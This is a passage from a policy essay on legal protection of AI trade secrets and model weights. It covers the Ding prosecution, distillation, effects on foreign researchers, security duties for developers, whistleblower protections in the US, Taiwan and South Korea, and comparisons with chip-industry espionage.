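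Punishment can't retrieve a copied file. The Next Web made this point about Google's material after Chhabria's ruling, and it would apply even more to model weights, which a thief can duplicate in minutes. But thieves don't always use or share what they copy right away. Ding argued that he never managed to disclose the secrets, and the FBI searched for evidence the day before his planned departure. An arrest can therefore prevent some of the harm if investigators act soon enough, though they would have much less time with weights, which a buyer could start using the same day.

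A serious objection to relying on criminal courts is that they have little reach over foreign recipients. Sanctions only partly solve this problem, because they can make a Chinese company's business harder but can't force it to delete a model. Martindale reports that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. A government that wants to punish recipients would have to weigh the value of the stolen secret against the harm that retaliation could do to its own companies.

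Distillation also weakens the case for a list. If the American agencies are right about its importance, a law aimed at insiders would not stop the main kind of loss. Supporters can reasonably reply that no law has to stop every kind of loss, and that distillation may become more tightly controlled, which would give rivals more reason to recruit insiders. The weakness matters mostly for setting priorities, since a ministry could spend years writing list entries for AI methods while competitors collected models' answers through paid accounts.

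#### The effect on researchers

The most serious harm may be to people who have stolen no secrets. The research organisation MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. Rules that treat links with China as suspicious would therefore affect a large share of the people whose work the law is supposed to protect.

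In April 2025, before Ding's trial, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go to trial, and the convictions for theft show that the evidence of wrongdoing was real. Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that being a bad employee isn't a crime and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law.

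An earlier American case shows how badly an investigation can go wrong. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* describes the prosecution of Hu, a scientist, over NASA research grants and his links with China. The judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he intended to deceive NASA. Hu's lawyer said the FBI had been looking for Chinese economic espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist".

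Hu's case concerned disclosure on grant documents, so it isn't direct evidence about trade secret laws. Supporters of a list could argue that precise entries would protect innocent researchers better than vague suspicion does. That may be true of an entry for copied files, but it is much less true of an entry for training methods, which researchers still know after they change jobs. Foreign researchers who feared an investigation could also choose to work elsewhere, and a rival country might gain their skills lawfully.

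### Making companies watch their own systems

Another view is that long prison sentences matter less than the security duties that apply once a technology is on a protected list. Park Kyo-sun of Shin & Kim argued for prevention in South Korea for similar reasons. RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" also focuses mostly on practical controls. It recommends keeping the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

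The chip cases partly support this view. TSMC's monitoring led to the arrests in the Tokyo Electron case, while nobody at Samsung seems to have noticed an engineer allegedly copying a process by hand. The same duty might work better at an AI developer, because software can record who opens a file of model weights and can block large transfers, though it would do less to protect an idea that someone remembers.

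A legal duty that only required companies to keep logs and use confidentiality agreements would have changed nothing at Google, which already did both. A more useful rule would require regular reviews of unusual access, outside tests of whether staff can remove protected files, and a new check whenever an investigator finds a suspicious transfer. If Google had made such a check on 8 December, it might have found the earlier uploads that week.

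This argument doesn't fully support copying either law. Taiwan's National Security Act doesn't require private companies to monitor access, though the need to prove "reasonable measures" gives them some reason to do so. South Korea imposes security duties but has enforced them weakly. A government could also require AI developers to take security measures, perhaps as a condition of state contracts or computing subsidies, without creating a new crime.

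Monitoring also has drawbacks for staff. Checks on file transfers are fairly easy to justify, but a company might also read private messages or track whom its researchers meet. The rules would need to limit what employers collect, because information gathered to catch thieves could also help a manager find an employee who had complained to a regulator.

### Staff who report dangers

Some people disclose AI secrets to protect the public. A researcher may want to report that a model failed a safety test or that a company misled the authorities about it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks publicly after other channels have failed.

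In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who reveals a secret to report that a company is taking serious but legal risks with an AI model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

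Engineers in other jobs still depend on general protections for reporting illegal conduct, and the California Act doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Taiwan's 2025 whistleblower law mainly covers government bodies and state-controlled organisations, so it would give little protection to a researcher at a private AI developer. South Korea protects people in private companies who report breaches of many listed statutes, even when the report contains confidential information. But someone who reports a danger that doesn't breach any of those statutes may not be protected.

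Adding AI models to Taiwan's core list without an exception could create a new risk for whistleblowers. Suppose a Taiwanese researcher sent records of a dangerous model to Britain's AI Security Institute. If the records contained listed secrets, the researcher might meet the definition of economic espionage, which applies even when the foreign state is friendly and doesn't require a bad motive. Prosecutors would probably not want to bring such a case, but few people would risk a five-year minimum sentence on that assumption. South Korea's main offence of leaking technology poses less risk to whistleblowers because it still requires an aim of unjust profit or harm to the owner.

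An exception limited to domestic regulators would be easier to defend on security grounds, since it would keep the secrets in the country. But it might not be enough if the regulator lacked the expertise to assess the danger. The dispute over Samsung's workplace safety reports also shows that a ministry responsible for protecting technology may not be the best judge of when safety justifies disclosure.

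### Where the comparison with chips works

The people and methods in AI cases resemble those in chip industry cases. Ding had authorised access, received an offer from a Chinese company while he was copying files, and hoped to use his employer's technology in a business of his own. Like chipmakers, AI developers also depend on outside companies. A cloud provider may store a model, a chip supplier may see plans for a data centre, and a reseller may give foreign rivals access to a model under another name. Checks on departing staff, contracts with suppliers and investigations of disguised recruiters could all apply to AI fairly directly.

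Chip theft is a weaker comparison when the stolen object is an AI model's weights. Even with Samsung's recipe, CXMT needed about seven years to reach mass production, because it still had to build a working production line. Someone who steals model weights has the finished product in one file and can run it on rented computers.

Ding's files were closer to a chipmaking process than to model weights, because Zhisuan would have needed thousands of chips, a lot of money and skilled engineers to turn Google's designs into a supercomputer. This may be one reason the theft seems to have done little practical damage. Ding's light sentence is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who gave a rival a complete model.

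Research know-how falls between these two cases, because a well-equipped AI company already has the computers and staff to try a new training method within days. The chip record is most relevant to AI hardware, which takes years to develop, and least relevant to a short idea that a competitor can test immediately.
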